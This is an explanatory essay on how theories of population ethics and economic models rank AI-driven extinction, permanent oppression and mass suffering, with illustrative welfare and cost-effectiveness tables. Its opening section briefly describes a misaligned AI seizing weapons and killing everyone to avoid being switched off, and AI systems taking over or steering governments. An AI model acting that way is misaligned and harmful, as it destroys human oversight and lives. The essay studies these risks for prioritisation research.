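# How AI risk priorities depend on population ethics: extinction, oppression and suffering under person-affecting and impersonal views

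## Extinction, oppression, mass suffering, and the theories that rank them

Advanced artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction, to a regime that people can never remove, or to suffering on an unprecedented scale. The governments, companies and charities working to prevent these outcomes have limited money and few specialists, so they have to decide which risks to prioritize. Part of that decision depends on facts about how likely each outcome is and how much anyone can do about it. The rest depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

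How these outcomes rank depends on population ethics because they differ in who gets to live. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent every later life. Lasting oppression would make the lives of later generations worse, but those generations would still exist. Mass suffering might fall on beings who would otherwise never have existed. Someone who thinks that merely possible people have no claim to come into existence will regard extinction mainly as eight billion deaths, while someone who also counts the lives it prevents may regard it as thousands of times worse.

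### Three bad outcomes

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out, whether or not AI successors survive. In one scenario, developers build an AI system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. The system gains control of factories, laboratories and weapons, and kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. It might then build a civilisation of machines.

Lasting oppression is a future in which people survive for a very long time under a regime they cannot remove. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario of how AI could bring this about. A US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under one secret council, where Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI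 advisers. By 2035, AI systems loyal to Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals and filter nearly everything citizens read, and a few executives steer the country without having staged a coup.

Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, the population rose up or a foreign power intervened. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could prevent all three. A government run by AI systems could preserve a dead ruler's values indefinitely. Strikes and uprisings would have no force once machines did the work and the fighting. A single world power would have no outside enemies to intervene.

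It is unclear whether people under such a regime would have lives worth living or lives worse than nothing. As an example of what a few people with unchecked power can do, 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The same page also describes a milder possibility, in which AI might produce so much wealth that even powerless people live better than today's very rich. Rulers who cannot lose power would also have less reason to censor or torture, although spite and fanaticism could still lead them to do so. 80,000 Hours does not find this possibility very convincing, but thinks it plausible enough to consider.

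An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni describes a future in which an interstellar civilisation uses digital minds that can suffer to perform the enormous computations it needs, and ignores their welfare. The suffering is an unintended by-product, as it is in factory farming, where the number of land animals killed each year for meat rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. In other s-risks, a malevolent person or a vengeful AI gains control of powerful technology and causes suffering on purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer.

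These outcomes can overlap. In LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, a two-by-two grid has an example for each combination of extinction and mass suffering:

- An AI wipes out humanity, and nothing suffers afterwards.
- An AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many alien civilisations full of suffering.
- Humanity survives in a universe that an AI has filled with severe suffering.
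- An AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without causing them immense suffering.

The last of these is a mild form of lasting oppression with a machine as the ruler. A human dictator could also combine oppression with an s-risk by tolerating or ordering the creation of suffering minds. Only extinction and lasting oppression exclude each other, because oppression requires living subjects.

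### Theories of population ethics

Ranking these futures requires a scale for how well a life goes. Philosophers usually put zero at the point where a life becomes worth living, so a life below zero is worse for the person who lives it than no life at all. Here, N is the number of people who ever live and w is their average lifetime welfare.

In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Greaves surveys the main theories and finds a serious objection to every one. This is to be expected, because several theorists have proved that no theory can satisfy every condition on certain short lists, even though each condition looks compelling by itself. Greaves says that choosing a theory appears to come down to which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

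Three of the theories are impersonal views, on which one outcome can be better than another even if it is better for nobody who would exist in both.

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, or the number of people times their average welfare (N × w). The view's appeal is that lives worth living are good, so more of them is better. The best-known objection is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous: for any population of very happy people, there is a better, much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at +10 have a total welfare of 100 billion, while two trillion people at +0.1 have 200 billion. Some philosophers accept the conclusion and attribute the revulsion to bias. Accepting it helps them answer the impossibility proofs that Greaves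 reviews, since each proof requires a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative.

On the average view, only average wellbeing, w, matters. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a vast population of barely happy people has a low average. But it implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives is sometimes better than adding people with good ones. If ten people are at +10, adding one person at -1 lowers the average to 9, while adding ten people at +5 lowers it to 7.5, so adding the one person with a bad life is better. Extinction also matters much less on the average view. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, describe humanity's continuation on this view as a matter of relative indifference, other things being equal. However, they note that living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations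 at today's level would still raise the average across all of history.

Critical-level views are variants of the total view. Each added life counts for its welfare minus a fixed amount c, the critical level, so the value of an outcome with N people at average welfare w is N × (w − c). Proponents set c above zero so that a huge population of lives barely worth living has negative value. But choosing c is difficult. If c is low, a large enough population with welfare just above c can still outrank a much smaller, very happy one, which is nearly the Repugnant Conclusion. If c is high, creating people whose lives are well worth living but fall below c makes the world worse, and can be worse than creating people who suffer.

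Many people reject the starting point of all three. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". This idea underlies person-affecting views, which hold that what matters is how particular people fare, so adding a happy person is not in itself an improvement.

That thought is hard to turn into a theory. The philosopher John Broome showed that adding a happy person cannot always leave the world exactly as good as it was. Suppose one could create the same person with welfare 5 or with welfare 100. If neither addition changed how good the world was, the two resulting worlds would be equally good, but the second is plainly better. Defenders of person-affecting views have therefore tried limiting whose welfare counts instead.

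Presentism counts only people alive at the time of the decision. Its appeal is that only these people are already here to make a claim on anyone. But it implies that two futures with equal numbers of people, none of them yet born, are equally good even if everyone lives in bliss in one and in hell in the other. Greaves calls this absurd and finds few if any serious defenders of presentism among philosophers.

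Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. It therefore includes future people whose existence does not depend on the decision, which answers part of the complaint against presentism. However, the ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. Suppose a person would be happy in option A and miserable in option B. If A and B are the only options, that person exists either way, and A is better. If an option C is added in which the person never exists, their welfare no longer counts, even when comparing A with B. AI policy choices have this structure when A is a flourishing future, B is lasting oppression and C is extinction. Different policies also usually lead to different individuals being born, a further complication known as the non-identity problem.

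The asymmetry is the view that we ought not to create bad lives but are not required to create good ones. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) explains its appeal in terms of victims. If we create someone whose life is miserable, that person has a complaint against us, but if we decline to create a happy person, nobody exists to complain. The best-known problem with the view arises when one choice would create both good and bad lives. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam can live alone with a good life, or he can be joined by Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. Only Abel would have a complaint, so it seems that none of the three should be created. By the same reasoning, humanity ought to die out, since any long future will contain some bad lives.

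Thomas does not find that reasoning compelling, because the good lives of Eve and Cain might justify creating the group even if they could never make it obligatory. A strict version of the asymmetry rules out this reply, since it gives no weight to added good lives but full weight to added bad ones.

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, or strict priority over it. To many people, extreme suffering seems urgent in a way that missing pleasure does not, which is the motive for these views. DiGiovanni distinguishes them from the asymmetry, which concerns only the creation of lives. Someone can accept the asymmetry and still think that making an existing person happier is as important as relieving another's pain. Suffering-focused views are hardest to accept when the priority is strict, because no amount of happiness can then make up for a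 single case of the worst suffering, and an empty universe is better than a nearly perfect one in which one person endures such suffering.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. There are 8 billion living people and 10^13 (ten trillion) possible future lives. If humanity flourishes, every life has welfare +10. Under mild oppression every life has +2, and under harsh oppression -2. In the s-risk case, the living have +2 each and the future minds have -10 each. Under extinction, the living have 0 because they lose the rest of their lives, and there are no future lives to count. The last three columns are in billions of units of welfare.

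| Future | Each living person | Each future life | Total view | Presentism | Strict asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +10 | +10 | 100,080 | 80 | 80 |
| Mild oppression | +2 | +2 | 20,016 | 16 | 16 |
| Harsh oppression | -2 | -2 | -20,016 | -16 | -20,016 |
| S-risk | +2 | -10 | -99,984 | 16 | -99,984 |
| Extinction | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the total view, total welfare is 100,080 lower under extinction than under flourishing, and 80,064 lower under mild oppression. The loss from mild oppression is thus 80% of the loss from extinction, even though everyone in the oppressed world has a life worth living. That share depends only on the drop in each person's welfare from 10 to 2, so it stays the same however many future people there are.

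The order is very different under the strict asymmetry. Extinction is now a loss of only 80, the welfare of the living, because the missing future lives would have been good and their absence doesn't count as a loss. Harsh oppression is a loss of 20,096, about 250 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the size of the future population, and would be about 250,000 with the 10^16 possible future people Thomas mentions. The results also depend on exactly where zero lies. Mild oppression is a loss of only 64, less than extinction, but a fall in welfare from just above zero to just below it multiplies the loss about 300 times.

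On presentism, the s-risk case has a value of 16 and extinction has a value of 0, so a future with ten trillion tormented minds ranks above extinction because none of those minds exists yet. This is a version of the bliss-or-hell objection, and most readers will probably count it against presentism rather than in favour of the s-risk.

Necessitarianism gives the same values as presentism whenever extinction is one of the options, because only people alive now then exist in every outcome. On a critical-level view, the ranking depends on the critical level, c. If c is 3, mild oppression scores about -10,000 and extinction scores -24, so a long future of lives at +2 is far worse than extinction. If c is 1, that future is better than extinction.

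### From the size of a loss to its priority

A risk's priority depends on its probability and on how much difference extra effort can make, as well as on the size of the loss. The probability estimates are rough. The economist Bryan Caplan put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism at 5% over the next thousand years, and 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, thinks the true figure is much lower. DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. DiGiovanni still argues for work on s-risks, partly because so few people do it that the best opportunities may still be open, and partly because avoiding the very worst outcomes may be easier than fully solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

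Two formulas bring these considerations together. They come from the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Let S be the probability that humanity survives and V the expected value of the future if it does. With the value of extinction set at zero, the expected value of the future is S × V. It follows that:

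- Reducing extinction risk is worth the change in survival probability times the value of survival: ΔS × V.
- Improving the future is worth the survival probability times the change in that value: S × ΔV.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 0.1% of the best feasible future (0.01 × 0.10), while raising the quality of the future by one percentage point is worth 0.8% (0.80 × 0.01), eight times as much. Removing all risk to survival would gain 2%, and making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. The 10% figure is disputed, and a figure of 90% would reverse the order. A percentage point of survival would then be worth 0.9% and a percentage point of quality still 0.8%,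 while removing all risk to survival would gain 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. The comparison also leaves out how hard each percentage point is to achieve, and Forethought says the case for improving the future is most likely to fail there.

In this model, Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive if an event this century makes it almost certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AI systems that leave nothing of value would count as such a failure, even though the systems live on. Mild oppression in the table has a fifth of the value of flourishing on the total view, so it would count as survival with a poor future. MacAskill also classes s-risks as failures of quality rather than survival.

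V in the first formula should be the expected value of the futures that would otherwise have been lost, because effort against extinction makes a difference only in worlds that would have perished. These worlds may be worse than average. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But a world that needed saving is 95% likely to be the badly run one, so the expected value of the future saved is only 1.9%, and preventing extinction is worth about a fifth of what the simple formula suggests. However, the worlds in danger could also be the valuable ones. If computing power can yield far more intelligence than anyone now knows how to extract, AI takeover is more likely and the best futures are also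 richer. Forethought thinks the first effect is stronger, but calls the matter debatable.

In both formulas, survival is worth promoting only if V is positive. The research organisation Sentience Institute stresses that the priority of extinction risk depends on human survival and expansion into space having a highly positive expected value. Whether they do depends on the theory as well as the facts. Suppose survival leads either to the flourishing future in the table or to harsh oppression. V is then positive on both the total view and presentism as long as the chance of harsh oppression is below 83%. On the strict asymmetry, the threshold is about 0.4%. If the chance is higher than 0.4%, that theory implies that the expected bad lives outweigh the value of survival to people now alive, so reducing extinction risk makes the expected outcome worse.

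## The total view: extinction first because of the people who would never live

On the total view, extinction is bad mostly because it prevents the good lives that would otherwise have followed, and the deaths of everyone now alive are a small part of the loss. Derek Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, even though it involves far fewer deaths. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction now would cut off nearly all of its possible history.

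Suppose there are 8 billion living people and 100 trillion (10^14) future ones. The 99% war kills 7.92 billion. Killing the remaining 80 million would also prevent 100 trillion lives, more than 12,000 times as many as the war had already taken. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, trace this argument through later cost-effectiveness studies of asteroids, climate change and pandemics. The argument depends on the assumption that the survivors of the 99% war would eventually rebuild and become as numerous as if the war had never happened.

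### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

The number of lives at stake depends mostly on whether civilisation spreads into space. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates this number for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. Computers drawing on one star's energy could perform about 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds at once. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore means the loss of about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than 10 trillion lives per second.

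Bostrom argues that someone who holds the total view should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict, even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of them, which is the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point chance of never using them. Bostrom therefore values one percentage point of risk reduction at more than 10 million years of delay.

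Bostrom points out that the argument also works for people with a broader idea of welfare, who value friendship, character or beauty, as long as they think these goods add up across people and count equally whenever they occur. The argument does assume that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly think most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to cross space could probably secure at least tolerable conditions.

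### What extra spending could achieve

Even a huge loss gives us a reason to act only if action can make it less likely. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) address this question with cost-effectiveness estimates in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Their benchmark is distributing bed nets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

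Most attempts to influence the far future fail because their effects fade. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for persistent states, conditions that last extremely long once the world enters them. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably but stays put if it drops into a hole. Extinction is one such persistent state, so even a small change in its probability affects the expected value of the whole future.

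The value of that change depends on the expected number of future lives, which is the sum of each possible number weighted by its probability. The most populous scenarios dominate this sum. Even a 0.01% credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, which they consider too low, and 10^18 as a more cautious one. They also try 10^14, which leaves out both space settlement and digital minds. Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years with 10 billion people in each century, which also gives 10^14.

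The following table gives the number of lives that $100 would save, or the equivalent in value, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
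| Bed nets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Work on asteroids and pandemics does better than bed nets only if the future population is very large. AI work does better than bed nets in every column, and by a factor of 4,000 in the last.

The AI figures also have the least evidence behind them. In surveys, experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, and Greaves and MacAskill reduce this to 0.1% over the next century to be conservative. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut this risk by at least a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. Multiplied by 10^14 lives, this comes to a billion lives for $1 billion.

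They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. Their figures also date from a time when the only major foundation focused on these issues spent under $30 million a year on them, and each extra dollar does less as a field grows. Still, even on the smallest estimate of the future's size, AI spending would have to be 4,000 times less effective than they suppose for bed nets to match it.

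Thomas illustrates how much the total view could require people now alive to sacrifice. Suppose a good future would contain 10^20 lives, and a policy replaces a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with an equal chance of that future. The policy is worth 10^20 × 10^-9 = 10^11 lives, or 100 billion. If future lives are about as good as present ones, this is 12.5 times the welfare of all 8 billion people alive today, so on the total view the policy would be worth adopting even if it destroyed all of those people's welfare.

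The result depends heavily on how many future lives are at stake. With 10^20 lives, a shift in probability of one in 12.5 billion is enough to balance the welfare of everyone alive. With 10^14, the shift must be one in 12,500.

Someone who accepts that more good lives are better can still resist the conclusion in two main ways. They can hold that welfare is not all that matters, and that the present generation has rights which limit what anyone may do to it for the sake of the future, an option Thomas mentions. Or they can reject the rule of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values. Greaves and MacAskill think their case survives many changes to its moral assumptions, but concede that it may depend on this rule.

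### Whether humanity would recover from smaller catastrophes

Alexandrie and Eden grant that value rises with the number of good lives and that most of those lives lie in the far future, but they question the demographic assumptions behind putting extinction first. They argue that preventing extinction has special priority only if two assumptions hold. The recovery assumption is that any catastrophe short of extinction has only a temporary effect on population. The life-saving assumption is that the most cost-effective way to raise the long-run population is to save lives rather than, say, expand the supply of natural resources.

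Their model has policymakers who care about people now alive and a philanthropist with a small budget who cares equally about every generation. Let U be the number of present lives after a catastrophe divided by the number there would have been without it, and let W be the same ratio for all present and future lives. Both equal 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 after extinction.

Policymakers divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good for the living. If a dollar did more against pandemics than against asteroids, they would move money to pandemics until the difference disappeared. At that point, a dollar reduces the probability of a catastrophe by an amount inversely proportional to 1 − U, the share of living people it would kill. The philanthropist multiplies that reduction by 1 − W, the share of all lives lost. The value of an extra dollar is therefore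 proportional to what Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio:

(1 − W) / (1 − U)

For extinction the ratio is 1. If humanity recovers from smaller catastrophes, their ratios are below 1 and preventing extinction is the better use of money. Whether it does recover depends on how many children the survivors have. Consider a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves farms and factories intact:

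- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. The survivors have more land and income each, so they have more children until the population returns to its old level. Over a long future the ratio is close to 0.
- If social norms determine family size, the survivors have as many children as before. The population stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, scarce labour raises wages. Higher income encourages people to have children, but higher wages also make the time spent raising them more costly. With typical parameter values, the population partly recovers from shocks that kill less than about 13%, while larger shocks cause a long-run fall that is even greater in proportion. The ratio is highest for a shock of about 35%.

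Alexandrie and Eden caution that the Barro-Becker numbers show only that ratios above 1 are possible. Their result for catastrophes that also destroy capital is more robust. If a nuclear war kills half of all people and destroys half of all factories and buildings, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages do not change, so the survivors have no new economic reason to have more children, and the population stays at half its former size. Alexandrie, summarising the version published in 2025, adds that the population does not recover even in the Malthusian model if the catastrophe destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

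Parfit's comparison reverses if the population never recovers. If a war that killed 99% of people left the population 99% smaller in every later century, it would prevent 99% of future lives, and killing the survivors as well would prevent only the remaining 1%.

The life-saving assumption fails in the Malthusian model, the one model that supports recovery. When land limits the population, preventing the permanent loss of farmland raises the number of people in every later generation and also has a ratio of 1. If the number of reachable galaxies eventually sets the limit, faster expansion into space would also have a permanent effect, although Alexandrie and Eden note that earlier work generally finds extinction prevention far more cost-effective.

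To show that other options could compete in practice, Alexandrie and Eden combine bed nets with investment. Saving a life costs about $5,000, and providing that person with an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. In the Barro-Becker model, the proportional increase in population is then permanent. If the future contains 10^24 lives, $100 spent this way adds 2.75 × 10^11 lives, which is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics but less than a third of the trillion they give for AI. Alexandrie and Eden do not recommend the scheme, because the result requires the model to hold indefinitely.

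The challenge is weaker for AI than it first appears. The ratio applies only where policymakers already spend the right amount on each risk for the sake of people now alive, but Greaves and MacAskill's case rests partly on the claim that AI safety is neglected. Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that advanced AI might bring back Malthusian conditions if machine labour and capital grew until energy or land ran short. Still, a war or pandemic that AI made possible could have permanent effects without killing everyone, and under the total view, there is no reason to treat it as a mere setback.

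### Whether the future would last

A second empirical objection is that humanity, if it survived AI, would still face a background hazard, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this continuing danger greatly reduces the value of safety work, even for someone who accepts the total view and expected value.

Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century from all causes. The expected value of the future is v × (1 − r) / r. If r is 20%, close to the figure that many people worried about existential risk give for this century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and if r is 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

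Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v / r, counting this century and the expected later ones. The gain is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth the same whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century, because a higher risk means that halving it prevents more but also that the expected future is shorter. Removing the century's entire risk would be worth one century of human life.

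This greatly lowers the AI estimate. For example, suppose each century has 10 billion lives and a 20% risk of extinction, and keep Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The gain is 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100. AI spending then does twice as much good as bed nets, compared with 4,000 times as much under the smallest estimate in the table.

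Even under more optimistic assumptions, the gain is modest. If the value of each century rises steadily, so that the hundredth from now is worth a hundred times the present one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. With no growth in value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once would be worth five-ninths of a century.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, given a billion-year future on Earth. But the risk in each century must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Thorstad also revises a well-known estimate for pandemic prevention. Under one of the three methods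 used in that estimate, saving a year of life costs $18 to $50. If the risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health work.

The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan, and later the philosopher Toby Ord, argued that humanity has become powerful before becoming wise, and that if it survives long enough to learn how to manage its technology, it could be safe for a very long time. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and accepts that it could restore the value of safety work. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. With a later risk of 0.01%, it is worth 160. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead of two, these values fall to 0.4 and 3 centuries, because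 humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

The reply works even if safety is unlikely to come. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the scenario in which the cut is worth 160 centuries, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, should value the cut at about 16 centuries. If lasting safety meant a risk of one in a million per century, a 0.1% chance of reaching it would give the same result. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the objection succeeds only against someone who is nearly certain that safety will never come, or who refuses to let small chances of huge futures decide the matter.

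Thorstad doubts that the arguments offered so far justify much credence. Future technology may be more dangerous than today's, and people who appeal to growing wisdom have said little about how it would reduce risk by the enormous factor required. For example, uniting the world under common institutions would make each large country consider at most about 20 times as many people as it does now, an increase that is orders of magnitude too small.

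Thorstad leaves open the possibility that advanced AI could end the period of danger by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. On the total view, this would make surviving the arrival of AI far more valuable and the character of that authority very important.

### Average and other non-additive views

The total view is additive, meaning each life contributes its own amount to the value of the world regardless of how other lives go. The average view is not additive, so Greaves and Ord could describe human survival on that view as a matter of relative indifference. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the difference may matter little in practice, because the average has to include everyone who ever lives, including animals and any aliens.

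Suppose there is a background population of Z beings, with average welfare z, whose lives our choices cannot affect. Adding F future people with average welfare f raises the overall average by F × (f − z) / (Z + F). If F is much larger than Z, the increase is roughly f − z, and doubling the number of future people makes almost no difference. If Z is much larger than F, the increase is roughly F × (f − z) / Z, and doubling the number of future people doubles it. In this second case, the average view gives nearly the same rankings as a critical-level view with its critical level at z.

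The background population is large. At least 10^11 wild mammals are alive at any time, and if a tenth of them die each year, more than 6 × 10^17 have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Counting all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20. If the human population stayed at today's size for another billion years on Earth, about 10^17 people would live in that time.

Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to make a catastrophe that prevents those 10^17 lives less likely. They give the background population an average welfare of 0, present people 1 and future people 2, and start from a 50% chance of catastrophe. Converted into the price of a one-in-a-million reduction in that chance, their results on the average view are:

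- With no background population, the reduction is worth 0.0002% of the present generation's welfare.
- With 10^13 background beings, it is worth 0.4%. This is a cautious count of past mammals that gives less weight to animals with short lives and small brains.
- With 10^20 background beings, it is worth 20 times the present generation's entire welfare, almost exactly what the corresponding critical-level view gives.

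If civilisation spread across the galaxy, its population would far exceed the number of animals that have ever lived on Earth. The average view would then match an additive one only if there were vast populations elsewhere in the universe, which is speculative. Survival is also good on the average view only if f is greater than z. Most wild animals die young, so z may be near zero or slightly negative, which favours human survival. But if most beings belong to flourishing alien civilisations, z could be higher than f, in which case humanity's survival would lower the average.

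A defender of the average view could ignore anyone whom present choices cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people with the same theory and the same information could then work against each other just because they lived at different times. Even with that restriction, the background population would be large, since most human decisions barely change the welfare of the trillion or so wild mammals that will live in the next century.

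They prove similar results for several egalitarian views, which converge on prioritarianism, an additive view that gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off. Rejecting additivity therefore does not reliably avoid the conclusion that the size of the future matters enormously.

### Extinction compared with permanent oppression

None of these arguments shows that extinction is worse than a permanent tyranny. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* advises minimising existential risk, which includes anything that would "permanently and drastically" curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A regime that kept every later generation in misery would fit that description just as well as extinction does.

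Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI, a trillion lives per $100, is similarly broad. It covers any AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, so it does not measure what preventing extinction alone would achieve. They present it as an example of improving a future that will be heavily populated either way. They worry about a takeover by AI systems, where the loss depends partly on whether the systems' own lives have value. They also worry that an authoritarian country will develop superintelligence first, use it to dominate the world and make its leader's values permanent. Such a regime might settle other stars too, since a ruler who wants grand temples or many followers could use more resources.

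In the earlier illustration, mild oppression lost 80% as much value as extinction on the total view, and harsh oppression lost more. A constant background hazard does not change these proportions, because it shortens free and oppressed futures alike. A regime that suppressed wars and dangerous research might outlast a free society. Its longer survival would reduce the loss if its subjects had lives worth living and increase it if they did not.

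If oppression would lose 80% as much value as extinction, preventing oppression comes first whenever the same effort would reduce its probability by more than 1.25 times as many percentage points as it would reduce the probability of extinction.

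## The interests of living people: economic models of growth, safety spending and extinction risk

Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which is a reason to prevent it even for someone who gives no weight to people who might never be born. Economists measure the strength of this reason with the methods governments use for road safety and air pollution. They have studied how much a country should spend to make AI safer, and how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth and longer lives. Their models support far more safety spending than there is now. The acceptable extinction risk in these models ranges from well under 1% to over 90%, depending on the assumptions.

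### The value of removing a 1% risk

US agencies that write safety rules value each life saved at around $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Jones also draws a comparison with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

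The benefit also depends on how much risk the money removes. In the model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of several years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the welfare from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β is a discount for having to wait for it. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in present enjoyment as it adds in expected future life. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

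s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and L is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. With $10 million per life and consumption of $56,000 a year, L is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so a country should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

Jones then solves the model with a fuller set of assumptions: the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. With no value placed on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

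| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

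Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew each one at random from a range, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65% of them, but zero in 33%.

The zeros come from cases in which the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. In the main case, removing the avoidable half of the risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP to people now alive. Spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is more than 1: that value (0.6), the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), and the number of years of spending (10). Here the product is 3. If money were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

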